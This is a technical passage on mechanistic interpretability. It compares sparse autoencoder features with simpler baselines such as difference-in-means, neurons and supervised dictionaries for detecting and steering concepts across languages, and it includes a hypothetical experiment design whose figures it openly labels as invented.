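Beating a random dictionary would show that the SAE has learned something useful, but its features could still be worse than a direction that a researcher can compute in minutes without an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, using 113 classification tasks and mostly layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes.

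For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best score on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with the five ordinary classifiers alone and once with the SAE probes added. They selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They also tried small training sets, unequal classes and deliberately wrong labels, where one might expect ready-made concepts to help most. The SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

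The experiment most relevant to cross-lingual claims used eight tasks in which the test examples differed from the training examples. In three of the tasks, they differed in language. Overall, logistic regression on the raw activations generalized better to the test examples than the SAE probe.

In one of the three language tasks, probes were trained on English sentences to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE probe did poorly when the language changed. Its eight strongest features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024, so some of the failure came from features that happened to be useful in the English data. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

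Three tasks are too few for a general conclusion, and "living room" is vocabulary, not grammar. Still, the result is a reason not to treat features and activations as interchangeable, because a model's activations can have more in common across languages than the features an SAE extracts from them.

The method of combining tokens also affects the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes looked promising when they could use every token instead of only the last, but ordinary probes with a better way of combining tokens achieved similar results. If a cross-lingual study sums SAE features over a whole sentence, its raw-activation baseline needs an equally good way of combining the sentence's tokens.

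### The difference between two averages

The simplest alternative needs no classifier. The researcher averages the activations of plural nouns and subtracts the average for singular ones:

d = mean(x for plurals) − mean(x for singulars)

The resulting direction d can detect plurals, since plural nouns should have higher values of d · x, and it can steer the model when added to an activation.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this difference-in-means method with SAEs and probes on Gemma-2 models. For detecting whether a text contains a concept, the mean AUC was 0.942 for difference-in-means, 0.940 for a linear probe and 0.695 for SAE features picked by their automatically written descriptions. Using labelled examples to pick the features instead raised the SAE score to 0.917.

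Most of the gap therefore came from choosing the wrong feature. Studies of grammar usually select features with treebank labels, so 0.917 is the fairer comparison. By that measure, a single SAE feature was almost as good a detector as the simplest baseline.

Wu and colleagues found that SAE features were much worse for steering than prompting, and worse than even simple baselines. Choosing features by their output scores, as Arad and colleagues did, closes part of this gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also partly rebut the finding. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned each feature's steering strength separately. On several of the sites, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, though prompting was still better.

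The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Tags such as "baseball" may be easier, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the benchmark's concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier tags alone don't explain why SAE steering scored nearly as well as prompting on the one rating that depends on the concept. They also found that their selected features steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions. So selection probably accounts for part of the improvement, but the claim that SAEs match LoRA needs a test on the same concepts.

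*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) reports that steering with one SAE feature beat difference-in-means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on following instructions. Keeping the feature at a constant strength often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie let the strength decay from token to token.

The largest published gap comes from CLaS-Bench, a multilingual benchmark that tests whether an intervention can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Its score combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the first figure comes from layer 20 and the second from layer 25, and that the layers were selected from different sets of candidates.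 The SAE itself may therefore account for only part of the gap. The task also differs from steering a grammatical concept because it requires features that distinguish languages rather than features that languages share.

### Neurons and supervised dictionaries

Individual neurons are the oldest alternative. Stańczak and colleagues had already used them to find partial overlap between languages, so that finding did not require SAEs. Their figures can't be compared directly with those of Brinkmann and colleagues because the models, ranking methods and overlap expected by chance all differ.

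A direct comparison would take little extra work. A researcher can apply the same attribution method to the 4,096 neurons at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using the same probes and sentences. If the top 32 neurons overlapped as much between Spanish and Turkish as the top 32 SAE features, after subtracting chance overlap in each case, the SAE would not be revealing any additional sharing.

A supervised dictionary is a stronger alternative. Instead of learning its directions from unlabelled text, the researcher computes one for each value of each concept. For nouns, this gives

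x ≈ average activation + u(number) + u(gender) + u(case)

In the simplest version, u(plural) is the average activation of plural nouns minus the average activation of all nouns. To change a noun from plural to singular, the researcher subtracts u(plural) and adds u(singular). For one concept with two values, this is the same as subtracting the difference-in-means direction d.

The two methods differ when concepts are correlated. Suppose 70% of the plural nouns in a sample are accusative, compared with 30% of the singular ones. Then d also contains 0.4 times the difference between accusative nouns and the rest, so subtracting d changes case as well as number. For such concepts, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the directions at once by linear regression, which separates number from case if the sample contains enough nouns of every combination of the two.

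In experiments with names in GPT-2 Small, replacing a single supervised direction gave the same prediction as swapping the full activations more than 80% of the time. Edits using SAEs trained on the task were less successful, even when they changed up to six features. Edits using SAEs trained on general text often had to change 32 or more features to have a clear effect.

Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss a concept the model uses. At one point in the network, the activation encoded both people's names, which mattered about equally for the output. The SAEs learned clear features for one name but few for the other, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the longer directions, the SAEs learned more features for the other name. If a model encodes number more strongly than gender on Spanish nouns, an SAE may similarly miss gender, while a supervised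 dictionary would still contain it.

### A fair comparison for the plural

One experiment on a plural feature P can include both kinds of baseline. All activations come from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, at the last token of each noun. Directions are chosen on English and Spanish nouns and tested on Turkish and Arabic nouns. Each language has equally many singular and plural nouns, and no noun appears in both the selection and test data. Swapping the two language pairs then shows whether the result depends on which pair was used to choose the directions.

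Every method gets the same labels and may use one direction. If the researcher allows four SAE features because the plural may be split across several, each alternative gets four directions too, for example from four rounds of iterative nullspace projection. Difference-in-means produces a single candidate, while an SAE has 32,768, some of which will look good by luck. If every feature classified 200 balanced examples at random, the best would still be right about 65% of the time. Scoring all methods on new nouns removes this advantage.

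For the output test, the researcher moves the activations in plural sentences the same distance against each direction and measures the drop in m, the model's preference for the correct verb. The figures below are invented.

| Method | AUC, English and Spanish | AUC, Turkish and Arabic | Drop in m, Turkish and Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE, feature P | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Frozen encoder, best feature | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
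| Frozen decoder, best feature | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.0 |
| SAE on a randomized model, best feature | 0.74 | 0.51 | not applicable |
| Best neuron | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.7 |

The last row alone is good evidence that the activation space is shared, because a direction computed from English and Spanish also separates Turkish and Arabic plurals and affects their verbs. The detection scores of the frozen-decoder autoencoder support the same conclusion, because its encoder learned to pick up the shared information even though the feature's decoder direction is random and doesn't affect the verb.

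The evidence about P comes from its scores taken together. P detects plurals in the test languages far better than the frozen encoder's best feature, and its direction affects the verb far more than the frozen decoder's does. No restricted dictionary has one feature that does both, so the trained SAE has learned a feature that Turkish and Arabic share with English and Spanish. The experiment should also include the soft-frozen version, but a good score there would be harder to interpret because its directions can adapt. The researcher should also train several SAEs from different random starting values, since a single success could be luck.

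P is still no better than difference-in-means in this example. Someone who wanted to know only whether the model represents the plural the same way across languages would not have needed an SAE. To show that P adds something, the researcher has to find a task on which it does better than difference-in-means.

One thing an SAE feature may add is a firing threshold that is the same in every language. Suppose d · x is typically 1 for English singulars and 3 for English plurals, but 4 and 6 for Turkish ones, because Turkish activations are shifted as a whole. Difference-in-means then has a perfect AUC within each language, but a threshold of 2, which works in English, would label every Turkish noun as plural. If P fires on plurals and stays silent on singulars in all four languages, it identifies plurals with a single threshold, which d can't do here without a correction for each language.

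The researcher can also compare the two methods on specificity, by testing both on phrases such as "much milk" and checking whether edits that have the same effect on m also change tense or case. If P leaves these unchanged in Turkish and Arabic but d changes them, the SAE has separated the plural from properties that the average mixes together. The researcher should run the same test on a supervised dictionary fitted by regression, because it may separate these properties without an SAE.

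Other results would change the conclusion about P. If difference-in-means worked in Turkish and Arabic but P did not, the languages would share a plural direction that this dictionary had split across features or missed, perhaps through absorption. If P worked but difference-in-means failed, the average might have picked up something specific to English and Spanish, such as a final *s*, that P ignores. If a feature from a frozen dictionary did as well as P on both detection and output, the experiment would give no reason to attribute the sharing to what the SAE learned.
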